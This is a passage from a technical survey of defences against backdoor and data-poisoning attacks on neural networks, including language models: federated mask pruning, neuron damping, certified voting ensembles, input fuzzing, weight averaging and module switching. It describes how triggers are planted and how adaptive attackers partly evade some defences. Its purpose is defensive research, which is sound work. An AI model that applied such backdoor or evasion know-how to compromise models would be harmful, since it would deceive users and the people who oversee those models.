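Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Lockdown* that pruning a backdoored model after federated training works badly. They used a defence that removes channels (groups of neurons) whose output is unusually sensitive to changes in the input. In a centrally trained network, the backdoor's channels stood out. In a federated one, all channels had similar sensitivities and weight sizes, and reducing the attack success rate to about 30% lowered clean accuracy by about 35 points. Huang and colleagues call this the poison-coupling effect.

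Their defence, Lockdown, tries to prevent it during training. Each client may train only a quarter of the parameters, marked by a mask. After each round, the client drops the parameters with the smallest values from its mask. Before the next round, it adds the same number of others, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data. Clients with clean data should rarely choose parameters that are useful only for recognising the trigger. After the last round, the server counts how many of the *M* clients' masks include each parameter *j* and keeps the parameter only if

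$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}m_{i,j}\ge\theta$$

where *m*ᵢ,ⱼ is 1 if client *i*'s mask includes the parameter and 0 otherwise. In the main tests there were 40 clients, four of them malicious, and *θ* was 20. The server therefore sets a parameter to zero if only the malicious clients use it.

Lockdown reduced the ASR from 86.4% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 when the classes were unevenly distributed among clients and each malicious client poisoned half of its images. Clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.1%, but triggered accuracy rose from 13.0% to 82.2%, close to the 85.9% of an undefended model trained without attackers. When the malicious clients poisoned only 5% of their images, the ASR under Lockdown was higher, at 7.6%, because their masks then resembled the other clients' masks.

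The defence assumes that malicious clients update their masks as instructed. All clients start with the same mask by default, so attackers who refuse to change theirs can keep the backdoor in parameters that many others still use. This raised the ASR to 86.3%, but making every client replace far more parameters per round lowered it to 4.6%. Huang and colleagues found no remedy for attackers who know which parameters the server will keep. Such attackers had an ASR of 44.7% when data was evenly distributed, although they would need access to the server's or other clients' masks.

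### Backdoors in skip connections

Some parts of a network's architecture may carry more of the backdoor than others. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* weakened the skip connections of a backdoored ResNet-18 one layer at a time. In certain layers, the ASR fell much faster than clean accuracy. These layers were similar for patch attacks and WaNet. A defender can therefore plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model and find the layer where that backdoor depends most on the skip connection. They then remove that connection from the suspect model and fine-tune the layer on clean images. The table shows the results for patch attacks.

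| Treatment | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Road signs clean accuracy | Road signs ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.02% | 96.96% | 98.25% | 95.38% |
| Remove the connection | 14.30% | 0.00% | 97.61% | 0.65% |
| Fine-tune the layer | 91.82% | 96.73% | 98.32% | 95.10% |
| Both | 89.08% | 0.31% | 99.62% | 0.33% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the connection damaged the network so badly that an attack success rate of zero means little. The road-sign result is better evidence, because the backdoor disappeared while the network kept nearly all its normal ability. But against WaNet, also on road signs, removing the connection reduced clean accuracy to 22.41%.

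Skip connections may carry much of a backdoor when a network has them, but a network can learn the backdoor without them. Reducing the gradients through these connections during training hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR), and attacks also succeed on networks that have no skip connections.

### Neurons that serve both the backdoor and the task

Neurons that respond to a trigger may also be essential for ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues varied DeCNIP's damping factor from 0, which removes the flagged neurons, to 1, which leaves them unchanged.

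| Damping factor *α* | Llama-3.1 ASR | Llama-3.1 HumanEval | Qwen3 ASR | Qwen3 HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.49% | 0.42% | 0.85% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 4.51% | 2.36% | 1.34% |
| 0.1 | 0.97% | 47.92% | 4.72% | 79.34% |
| 0.25 | 1.81% | 48.52% | 41.67% | 79.51% |
| 0.5 | 15.28% | 48.76% | 68.47% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 86.53% | 48.90% | 78.47% | 80.98% |

Removing about 0.1% of the neurons stopped the backdoor but also destroyed almost all ability to write programs. The flagged neurons therefore support both the backdoor and programming, and DeCNIP works because a tenth of their normal strength is enough for programming but not for the backdoor. The margin is narrow on Qwen3, where raising *α* from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the ASR ninefold but changed the programming score by only 0.17 points. A defender who watched that score would not notice the increase in ASR.

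A defender could prune or damp more strongly until clean accuracy begins to fall, which is fine-pruning's stopping rule. This works only if the backdoor fails first. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) presents a backdoor for which clean accuracy and the ASR both stay high through most of the pruning and then collapse together, so no stopping point removes the backdoor and leaves a useful network.

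*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) prunes only the shared components that are highly relevant to both the normal task and the backdoor task. It tests each choice twice, first by removing the components it assigns to the backdoor, then by keeping them and removing the ones it assigns to the normal task. The second test, which resembles making a backdoor expert, checks whether the method has distinguished the two sets of components.

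Published results can make choosing a pruning depth look easier than it is. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined a benchmark that sets the threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning using the attack success rate (ASR) on test images. With that threshold, the defence lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network without a working backdoor by 2.49 points. A real defender would need a rule that does not use the ASR, and with such a rule the drop was 6.44 points.

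## Voting among several models or several copies of an input

Voting dilutes a backdoor if enough of the votes are unaffected by it. A developer who controls training can train several models on separate parts of the data, and can then prove how much poisoned data the vote tolerates. Someone who has only a finished model can instead run it on several altered copies of an input and take a vote among the outputs.

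### A vote with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into *k* parts and train one network on each. A hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, the part is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by *k*. An example's part therefore depends only on that example, so an attacker cannot move it by changing other examples. To classify an input, each network votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of classes.

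Let *n*꜀ be the number of votes for the winning label *c*, and *n*꜀′ the votes for another label *c*′. The certificate for an input *x* is

$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the indicator 𝟙 adds one vote to a rival that would win a tie. The theorem states that inserting or deleting at most *ρ̄*(*x*) training examples, in any combination, cannot change the winner.

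Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part, and so at most one network. The other networks stay the same because Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the training examples and the random seeds. At worst, the affected network switches its vote from the winner to the closest rival, which narrows the gap by two votes. After *ρ* insertions or deletions, the gap has narrowed by at most 2*ρ* votes, so the winner still wins if it led by at least 2*ρ* votes, or 2*ρ* + 1 if the rival would win a tie.

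Suppose 50 networks vote on a CIFAR-10 picture, with 30 votes for "airplane", 12 for "ship" and the rest scattered. The gap is 18, so the certificate is nine. Nine changes could at most bring the vote to 21 against 21, and "airplane" wins the tie because it is first in the list. If the two counts were reversed, nine changes could create a tie that "ship" would lose, so the certificate would be eight.

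Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may be assigned to a different part. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers nine inserted images but only four altered ones.

### What the certificate means for a triggered input

The theorem applies to any fixed input, including a picture of a frog with a trigger patch. If the attacker made no more changes to the training data than the certificate for that picture allows, the ensemble gives the picture the same label as an ensemble trained on clean data would. The clean ensemble never learned the trigger, so it will usually label the picture "frog". But if the patch makes the clean ensemble label it "airplane", the ensemble trained on the poisoned data will make the same mistake. The ASR on certified inputs therefore stays at the baseline.

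The developer can calculate the certificate without the clean data. The theorem works in both directions, so they can count the votes of networks trained on possibly poisoned data. If the certificate is nine and their data differs from the clean version by at most nine changes, an ensemble trained on the clean version would make the same prediction.

However, published certificates are for ordinary test images. A trigger patch can make some voters misclassify an image even if none of them has a backdoor. That would narrow the gap in votes, so the same image may have a smaller certificate with the trigger than without it.

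### How much poison the guarantee covers

Levine and Feizi report how many changes they can allow and still certify the correct label for half the test images. The last column below shows the average accuracy of a single voter.

| Dataset | Parts | Changes certified for half the images | Clean accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
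| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| Road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| Road signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

A certificate cannot exceed *k*/2, so large certificates require many parts. But with more parts, each network trains on fewer examples, so the networks become less accurate and agree less often. On MNIST, networks trained on only 20 images each still make a good ensemble. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 reduces both the accuracy and the typical certificate. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half the images, so fewer than half can be certified.

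The usual CIFAR-10 test, in which the attacker patches 5,000 existing images, amounts to 10,000 changes, but the guarantee covers only nine. To certify 10,000 changes, even when all voters agree, a developer would need at least 20,000 parts, with 2.5 images in each on average. Weaker attacks also exceed the guarantee. Some backdoors need only 50 poisoned images, which count as 100 changes if the attacker alters existing ones, and certifying 100 changes takes at least 200 parts.

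The theorem gives no reason to expect protection beyond its certificate. If an attacker poisons 5,000 images, each of 50 voters receives about 100 of them among its 1,000 training images. Each voter's training data is then 10% poisoned, and the voter may well learn the backdoor.

Levine and Feizi's certificates allow the attacker to change the training data differently for each test image. This makes them pessimistic for backdoors, which have to work on many images with a single set of poisoned examples.

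Another version of the method defends against attackers who can change labels but not images. All the voters share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this tolerates 392 label changes for half the test images, at a clean accuracy of 89.02%. It doesn't cover an attacker who stamps a patch on training images, because the patch changes the images that all the voters learn features from.

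### Letting voters share examples

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes Finite Aggregation, which lets several voting networks train on the same example. The method splits the data into *kd* small parts and trains *kd* networks, each on *d* of the parts. Each network still trains on 1/*k* of the data on average, and each example still reaches 1/*k* of the networks, but there are *d* times as many networks to train.

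The benefit comes from a more exact count of the damage. In the original method, the proof charges every change the maximum of two votes. In Finite Aggregation, a poisoned example in part *j* affects a known group of *d* networks, some of which may not have voted for the winner anyway. Let *v*ⱼ(*c*) be the share of that group voting for the winner and *v*ⱼ(*c*′) the share voting for the rival. The charge for the part is

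$$\Delta_j=1+v_j(c)-v_j(c')\le 2$$

The prediction withstands *ρ* changes if the *ρ* largest charges add up to at most *k* times the gap in vote shares, with a small correction for ties. In the earlier example of 30 votes against 12, *k* = 50 and the gap is 36 percentage points, so *k* times the gap is 18. With *d* = 4, the largest charge is 1.5 if at most three networks in any group vote for the winner and the fourth votes for the rival. The ensemble then withstands 18/1.5 = 12 changes, compared with nine before.

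The measured gains are smaller. At equal clean accuracy, Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a correct, certified label by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the road signs.

Bagging, an older method of building ensembles, trains each network on examples drawn at random from the whole training set, with repeats allowed. One poisoned example can therefore reach many networks, and it tends to reach more of them when the samples are larger. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation, for a close variant of bagging, to train each network on half the data for the best accuracy, but this would let a single poisoned example reach half the networks. Certified bagging uses much smaller samples.

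With random samples, the guarantee also becomes probabilistic, because it depends on the share of votes each label would get over all possible samples, which the developer can only estimate from a limited number of networks. Levine and Feizi compare the worst cases for a dataset of 60,000 examples, 50 labels per voter and 200 changed labels. With random samples drawn without repeats, 15.4% of voters would be trained on at least one changed label, compared with at most 16.7% with separate parts. Random sampling is slightly better in theory, but the developer loses the advantage when estimating the vote shares. According to Wang, Levine and Feizi, the original method certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten changes and about 34% against twenty. Methods based on random samples certify less than 40% and 25%, respectively, and their certificates have an error rate of 0.1%. The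 comparison isn't exact, because those methods allow for a somewhat broader range of attacks.

### Attacks larger than the certificate

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested how voting performs when the attacker poisons more images than the certificate covers. They used the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The trigger was a black square in the middle of the image, either 16 pixels or one pixel wide. The attack columns show the attack success rate (ASR) for a given number of poisoned images.

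| Voters | Clean accuracy | Large square, 32 images | Large square, 1,281 images | One pixel, 1,281 images | One pixel, 3,843 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 70.27% | 99.49% | 67.36% | 80.89% |
| 3 | 35.92% | 54.20% | 99.06% | 15.45% | 75.04% |
| 7 | 25.96% | 47.36% | 99.03% | 1.91% | 29.08% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 22.51% | 99.00% | 0.35% | 2.13% |

Sixteen voters can certify robustness to at most eight changes, or four altered images. In practice, they nearly stopped the one-pixel attack with 3,843 altered images, but they had almost no effect on the large-square attack once the attacker had poisoned 0.1% of the data.

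Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to what they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data gives each voter fewer poisoned images but about the same percentage of them. With 16 voters, 1,281 poisoned images become about 80 each. A network can memorise 80 images with one black pixel without learning that the pixel matters in general, but 80 images are enough to teach it a conspicuous square. The protection therefore depends on how hard the trigger is to learn, and an attacker can weaken it by choosing a more visible trigger.

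The loss of accuracy is severe. Wang and Feizi also made the voters' networks narrower to save computing time, but this explains little of the loss. The four-voter ensemble reached 32.06% accuracy, while a single network as narrow as its voters reached 50.72% when trained on all the data. The loss is smaller on an easier task, where an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the top 100 of 1,000. Accuracy on this task falls from 97.03% with one network to 92.70% with three voters and 83.17% with 16.

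Sixteen narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide one, but they took 119 seconds to classify the 50,000 validation images, compared with 15 seconds for the wide one.

Wang and Feizi conclude from these results that the number of voters should not exceed the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one network needs to reach acceptable accuracy. A developer can estimate how many examples are needed by training one network on a small fraction of the data.

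The same ratio may limit every defence against poisoning. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples for an accurate prediction, then the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate in a training set of size *N* is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. They prove this for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. If the conjecture holds in general, voting among separately trained models is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. Improving those models would then be the main way to get larger certificates. In their tests, better image augmentation doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the road signs, without a loss of accuracy.

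### Newer certificates

The original proof assumes that one changed example is enough to change a voter's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label changes each voter can withstand, then finds the fewest an attacker would need to change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose ten voters split seven to three, with ties going to the leader. An attacker must change three votes, so the original proof certifies the prediction against two label changes. If changing any voter's vote takes 40 label changes, the attacker needs 120, and the new method certifies the prediction against 119.

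On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes this method certified with ten parts was up to 26.5% higher than the older method achieved with 1,000. This suggests that strong certificates may not require very many parts. However, the result covers only label changes, and the main experiments used a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks. Nobody has shown a comparable improvement against attackers who also put a patch on the images.

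Other work brings the trigger itself into the guarantee. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this by adding random noise to the test input as well as splitting the training data. Let *p* be the share of votes for the leading label, counted over voters and noisy copies, *R* the number of training changes, *δ* the size of the change to the test input and *σ* the strength of the noise. For two classes, the leader's share after the attack is at least

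$$\left(1-\frac{R}{k}\right)\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1-p}{1-R/k}\right)-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 parts, *p* = 90%, ten training changes and a trigger as large as the noise (*δ* = *σ*), the bound is 53%, so the label is safe. With 15 training changes it is 49%, and the guarantee lapses.

This covers only faint triggers. One of the paper's MNIST experiments allows the test image to change by a Euclidean distance of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes the image by a distance of 1.

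Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, similarly extend bagging by adding noise to the training images, labels and test input. Their certificates have four separate limits: how many training examples the attacker changes, how far they alter each image, how far they alter each label, and how far they alter the test input. These limits describe a backdoor attack better than a single count of changed examples.

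These methods still need enough data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify the points of a graph when only some points have labels. When an attacker can change both labels and links, the data can be divided into only about ten parts, and the method can certify hardly any predictions against even one change.

### Voting on text

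Voting is more complicated for language models because they produce an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt the method to fine-tuning. They split the fine-tuning data into parts, train a copy of the model on each and have the copies vote on the next token. Every copy then continues from the winning token. Changing any one token changes the answer, so the answer's certificate is the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

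They distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker cannot change the answer at all, and validity means that the attacker cannot force a particular harmful answer. Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote to begin the answer with "Sorry" and eight with "I". An attacker who switches three votes from "Sorry" to "I" gives "I" a majority of 11 to 9. To make the answer begin with "Sure", which no model chose, the attacker has to switch eight votes, six from "Sorry" and two from "I", which leaves each of those words with six.

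In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on each. The ensemble chose the correct tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change 249 examples to force a different valid tool call, close to the theoretical maximum of 250. The models must have voted almost unanimously, even though each was fine-tuned on only 100 examples. This contrasts sharply with the results on CIFAR-10, probably because a pretrained model needs few examples to learn the task.

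All 500 voters start from the same pretrained model, so if it already contains a backdoor, they may all share it. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the fine-tuning data. Voting is also slow: one response took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor that ran the models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

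Certificates are weaker for longer answers. With a dataset of human preferences split into 20 parts, the first token from a one-billion-parameter model was stable against one change for 94.64% of prompts and against nine changes for 45.54%. The stable part of an answer averaged 6.14 tokens against one change and half a token against nine. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised first-token stability against nine changes to 62.01%.

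Voting again protected against a real attack better than its certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up particular subjects, such as Tesla. Across three language models, four subjects and two settings for randomness, the attack success rate ranged from 1.33% to 48.9% for a single model and never exceeded 5.73% for the ensemble. Poisoning overfitting could also explain this result.

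Someone with several finished language models but no control over their training can combine their outputs in similar ways. At each step, they can average the probabilities that the models give to the next token, or count each model's most probable token as a vote. Averaging gives more weight to a confident model, which can help a backdoor. Suppose one model's backdoor gives a token 99%, while two clean models agree on another token but give it only 30% each, because many continuations are plausible. Averaging gives the backdoor's token 33% and the other token 20%, but the other token wins a vote two to one.

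Defenders can also let each model write a full answer and then choose among the answers. A plain vote works for short answers, such as a label or a number. For longer text, two models rarely write exactly the same words, which splits the vote among many slightly different versions, so the defender has to score the answers in some other way. Ghitu and Wicker suggest voting on phrases as a compromise.

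In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how output ensembles affect ownership marks, backdoors that a model's owner plants to identify the model later. In ensembles of three models, combining outputs token by token suppressed 100% of the marked responses. Choosing among finished answers suppressed 78% to 100% on average, depending on the type of mark.

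### Voting over altered copies of one input

A user with only one model can take a vote among its predictions on several copies of an input. Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020) describe this method in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*. They add different noise to each copy of a test image and take the majority label. They reason that because an image contains many features of the real object but only a few of the trigger, moderate noise can obscure the trigger and leave enough of the object for the network to recognise.

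It is hard to choose the noise without knowing the trigger, so Sarkar and colleagues use dummy triggers of their own, such as a dot or a small pattern. For each one, they plot accuracy on noisy images against the amount of noise. This presumably requires a network they have backdoored themselves, and they note that the choice of noise depends only on the dataset. The best amount differs somewhat between dummy triggers, so they use several copies of the image with different noise settings. The noise can be uniform, Gaussian or limited to random parts of the image.

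On triggers not used for this choice, the vote improved accuracy by 91.8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. These figures measure whether the network recovers the true label, which is a stricter test than the attack success rate. Accuracy on images without a trigger stayed about the same. The vote took at most 4.2 milliseconds when the copies ran in parallel and 97.3 milliseconds when they ran one after another.

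The chosen noise suppressed most of the dummy triggers, but the smaller gain on CIFAR-10 suggests that many triggers survive on colour photographs. Blended triggers are likely to survive because they cover the whole image, so noise can't hide them without also hiding the object. WaNet is also likely to survive because it adds no pattern for noise to hide. A large patch could survive too, since Goldwasser and colleagues' result on noisy copies requires a trigger that is small compared with the noise. The same backdoored network classifies every copy, so if a trigger survives in most of them, the vote returns the target label.

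## Averaging or exchanging the weights of several models

To have several trained models vote, the defender must run all of them on every input. If the models have the same architecture, the defender can instead combine their weights into a single network, which takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed this for people who download language models from public repositories. Their method, weight averaging (WAG), requires no training data, clean dataset or retraining, and the defender doesn't need to know which models have backdoors.

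If the *n* models have weights *W*₁ to *W*ₙ, the merged model's weights are

$$W'=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i$$

Each weight is the mean of the weights in the same position in the *n* models, so the architectures must be identical. The models must also perform the same task, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative.

### Why the task survives and the backdoor fades

Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can use the same neuron for unrelated purposes, and averaging their weights would mix these purposes up. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network largely avoid this problem because their weights have moved only a short distance from the same starting point.

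Write *W*₀ for the pretrained weights, and suppose that fine-tuning changes model *i* by *s* + *b*ᵢ, where *s* is what it learns about the task and *b*ᵢ is its backdoor. The average is then

$$W'=W_0+s+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i$$

Averaging the weights of *n* models preserves the full strength of the task, which every model learned, but leaves a backdoor present in only one model with 1/*n* of its strength.

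This is a simplification, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, discuss an observation called cross-task linearity that partly justifies it. If two models *θ*ᵢ and *θ*ⱼ come from the same pretrained network, and *f* is the features that a layer computes for some input, then

$$f\big(\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\theta_j\big)\approx\alpha f(\theta_i)+(1-\alpha)f(\theta_j)$$

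for any *α* between 0 and 1. They prove that the error is at most *α*(1 − *α*)*λ*‖*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ‖²/2, where *λ* limits how sharply the features curve along the line between the two models. The approximation is therefore most reliable for models that stayed close together.

A merged model behaves roughly like an average of the originals, and a strong backdoor can still dominate it. Suppose three models each score "positive" 4 points higher than "negative" for a certain review. One of them has a backdoor that adds 10 to the score for "negative" when the trigger is present. Averaging that model with one of the others reduces the added score to 5, which still exceeds the lead of 4. Averaging all three reduces it to about 3.3, so "positive" wins. The other models can have backdoors of their own, as long as they don't respond to this trigger.

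### Results on text classifiers

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with a poisoning rate of 20% and "negative" as the target label. They used five attacks. The attack they call BadNet uses rare words as its trigger, the second uses an inserted sentence, and the third uses a syntactic paraphrase. LWS replaces words with synonyms, and BITE links many ordinary words to the target label. The table shows the ASR of each attack.

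| Models in the average | Rare words | Sentence | Paraphrase | Synonyms | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoored model alone | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 81.5% |
| That model and a clean one | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| All five and a clean one | 12.7% | 3.9% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| A clean model alone (baseline) | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% |

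Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one of them with a clean model. This fits the formula, because each backdoor had a fifth of the weight instead of half. Clean accuracy was about 93% for every averaged model, slightly higher than for the backdoored models alone.

The next table gives averages over the five attacks for the six-model merge. The task in the QNLI dataset is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

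| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Baseline ASR | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

The backdoors accounted for only about 8 points of the 50.5% ASR on OLID, the collection of social media posts, because even a clean model gave the target label, "not offensive", to 42.4% of the triggered offensive posts. On QNLI the backdoors added about 11 points, although the ASR was much lower.

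A rival method, DAN, had a lower average ASR on OLID, at 27.2%. However, DAN detects triggered inputs instead of classifying them, so its ASR can fall far below the baseline. Arora and colleagues also note that DAN requires knowing in advance how many inputs carry a trigger.

The results on SST-2 changed little with the poisoning rate. For the synonym attack, the ASR after averaging was 26.8% at a rate of 1% and 32.0% at 20%. More elaborate ways of merging didn't help much. Fisher merging, which gives more weight to parameters that seem important to a model, left an average ASR of 23.5%. TIES-Merging, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts over the direction of the rest, left 22.8%. Averaging also worked on larger models, where the ASR for the rare-word attack was 7.0% on Llama-2-7B and 5.0% on Mistral-7B.

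Averaging can also suppress backdoors in models that generate text. In one test, a trigger made a model write a malicious string 98.5% of the time. After Arora and colleagues averaged the model's weights with those of a clean model, this fell to 2.0%. The merged model still had some of the damage that the backdoor training had done to ordinary ability. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8%, the backdoored one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%.

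### Too few models

Defenders will rarely find several models trained on the same data. Arora and colleagues therefore merged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on other review datasets (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon). The table shows the results for the rare-word attack.

| Clean models added | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 91.3% |
| Amazon | 78.0% | 91.7% |
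| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8% | 91.0% |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8% | 91.4% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 91.2% |
| All three | 13.1% | 91.1% |

Adding one model wasn't enough. The IMDB model had almost no effect, possibly because IMDB is by far the smallest of the three datasets, so the model trained on it may have moved least from the shared starting point. Clean accuracy was nearly the same in every row, so a defender couldn't use it to tell whether the backdoor had survived.

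A more realistic test used eight sentiment models from Hugging Face, a public repository, without knowledge of how they were trained. Each backdoored model was merged with every possible pair of the eight. These three-model averages had much lower attack success rates than the backdoored models alone.

The length of training matters too. When Arora and colleagues merged a model backdoored over nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, the ASR was 67.3%, well above that of their other combinations. More training usually moves a model further from its starting point, which would make its backdoor larger in the average. When they merged six models, using 200 random combinations of training lengths, the ASRs stayed close to the baseline.

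### Exchanging modules instead of averaging them

Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, looked for a method that works with only two models. They build a network by taking some weight matrices, or modules, from one model and the rest from the other, without scaling any of them down. They reason that a backdoor depends on several modules working together and that two models rarely store their backdoors in the same modules, so mixing the modules should break both backdoors.

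They first analyse a network with two layers and no activation function, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Both models start from the same pretrained weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, which perform the ordinary task. Fine-tuning then changes the layers of model *i* by Δ₁ⁱ and Δ₂ⁱ and so adds its backdoor. Multiplying out gives

$$(W_2+\Delta_2^i)(W_1+\Delta_1^i)=W_2W_1+B^i+\Delta_2^i\Delta_1^i,\qquad B^i=W_2\Delta_1^i+\Delta_2^iW_1$$

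The analysis treats *B*ⁱ as the backdoor and drops the last term. When Li and colleagues measured that term in simulated networks with weak or moderate backdoors, and in the attention layers of RoBERTa-large, it was less than 4% of the size of *B*ⁱ.

Averaging models *i* and *j* gives a backdoor term of (*B*ⁱ + *B*ʲ)/2, which contains both backdoors at half strength. Taking the first layer from *i* and the second from *j*, or the reverse, gives

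$$B^{ij}=W_2\Delta_1^i+\Delta_2^jW_1,\qquad B^{ji}=W_2\Delta_1^j+\Delta_2^iW_1$$

Each of these contains one part of each backdoor at full strength. To compare the methods, Li and colleagues add up the distances between a merged model's output and the outputs of the two originals. For an input *x*, let

$$a=W_2(\Delta_1^j-\Delta_1^i)x,\qquad b=(\Delta_2^j-\Delta_2^i)W_1x$$

The averaged model is at a distance of ‖*a* + *b*‖/2 from each original, or ‖*a* + *b*‖ in total. A switched model is at a distance of ‖*b*‖ from the original that supplied its first layer and ‖*a*‖ from the other. Their theorem then follows from the triangle inequality:

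$$\|a+b\|\le\|a\|+\|b\|$$

The total distance from a switched model's output to the outputs of the two backdoored models is therefore at least as large as the averaged model's. In 1,000 simulated pairs of networks, the switched models also moved further from the backdoors than the averaged models, while the outputs of both kinds stayed close to the pretrained network's. This held for three common activation functions.

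The theorem doesn't prove anything about the ASR. An output can be far from the backdoored outputs and still be incorrect, and the inequality also applies to clean inputs, on which a defender would want the merged model to agree with the originals. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one switched model over the other, because both have the same total distance, ‖*a*‖ + ‖*b*‖, although their ASRs can differ greatly in experiments.

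The derivation also drops the term Δ₂ⁱΔ₁ⁱ, which best matches the idea of modules working together. If the first layer learns to detect the trigger and the second learns to turn that detection into the target label, this term captures their combined effect. Averaging two models leaves a quarter of it, while switching replaces it with a mismatched product such as Δ₂ʲΔ₁ⁱ. The term is small overall but could matter more on triggered inputs, so the case for switching in deep networks depends on experiments.

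### Choosing the modules

RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with six weight matrices each, or 144 modules. With two source models, there are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to assign them, about 2 × 10⁴³. Li and colleagues give each assignment *s* a score:

$$F(s)=-A_{\text{intra}}-A_{\text{cons}}-A_{\text{res}}-B_{\text{bal}}+R_{\text{div}}$$

The three *A* terms count connected modules that come from the same model. *A*_intra covers connections within a layer, *A*_cons covers those between neighbouring layers, and *A*_res covers those through skip connections, whose weight halves with each additional layer they span. *B*_bal penalises taking too many modules of one type from the same model, and *R*_div rewards different arrangements in different layers.

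An evolutionary search looks for an assignment with a high score. It starts with random assignments, then repeatedly selects a good one, changes it slightly and discards the lowest-scoring ones. Two million rounds took 2.6 hours on one ordinary processor. The score depends only on the architecture, so the search doesn't run any models, and a defender can reuse the result. Li and colleagues also used the assignment found for RoBERTa-large on BERT-large and DeBERTa-large.

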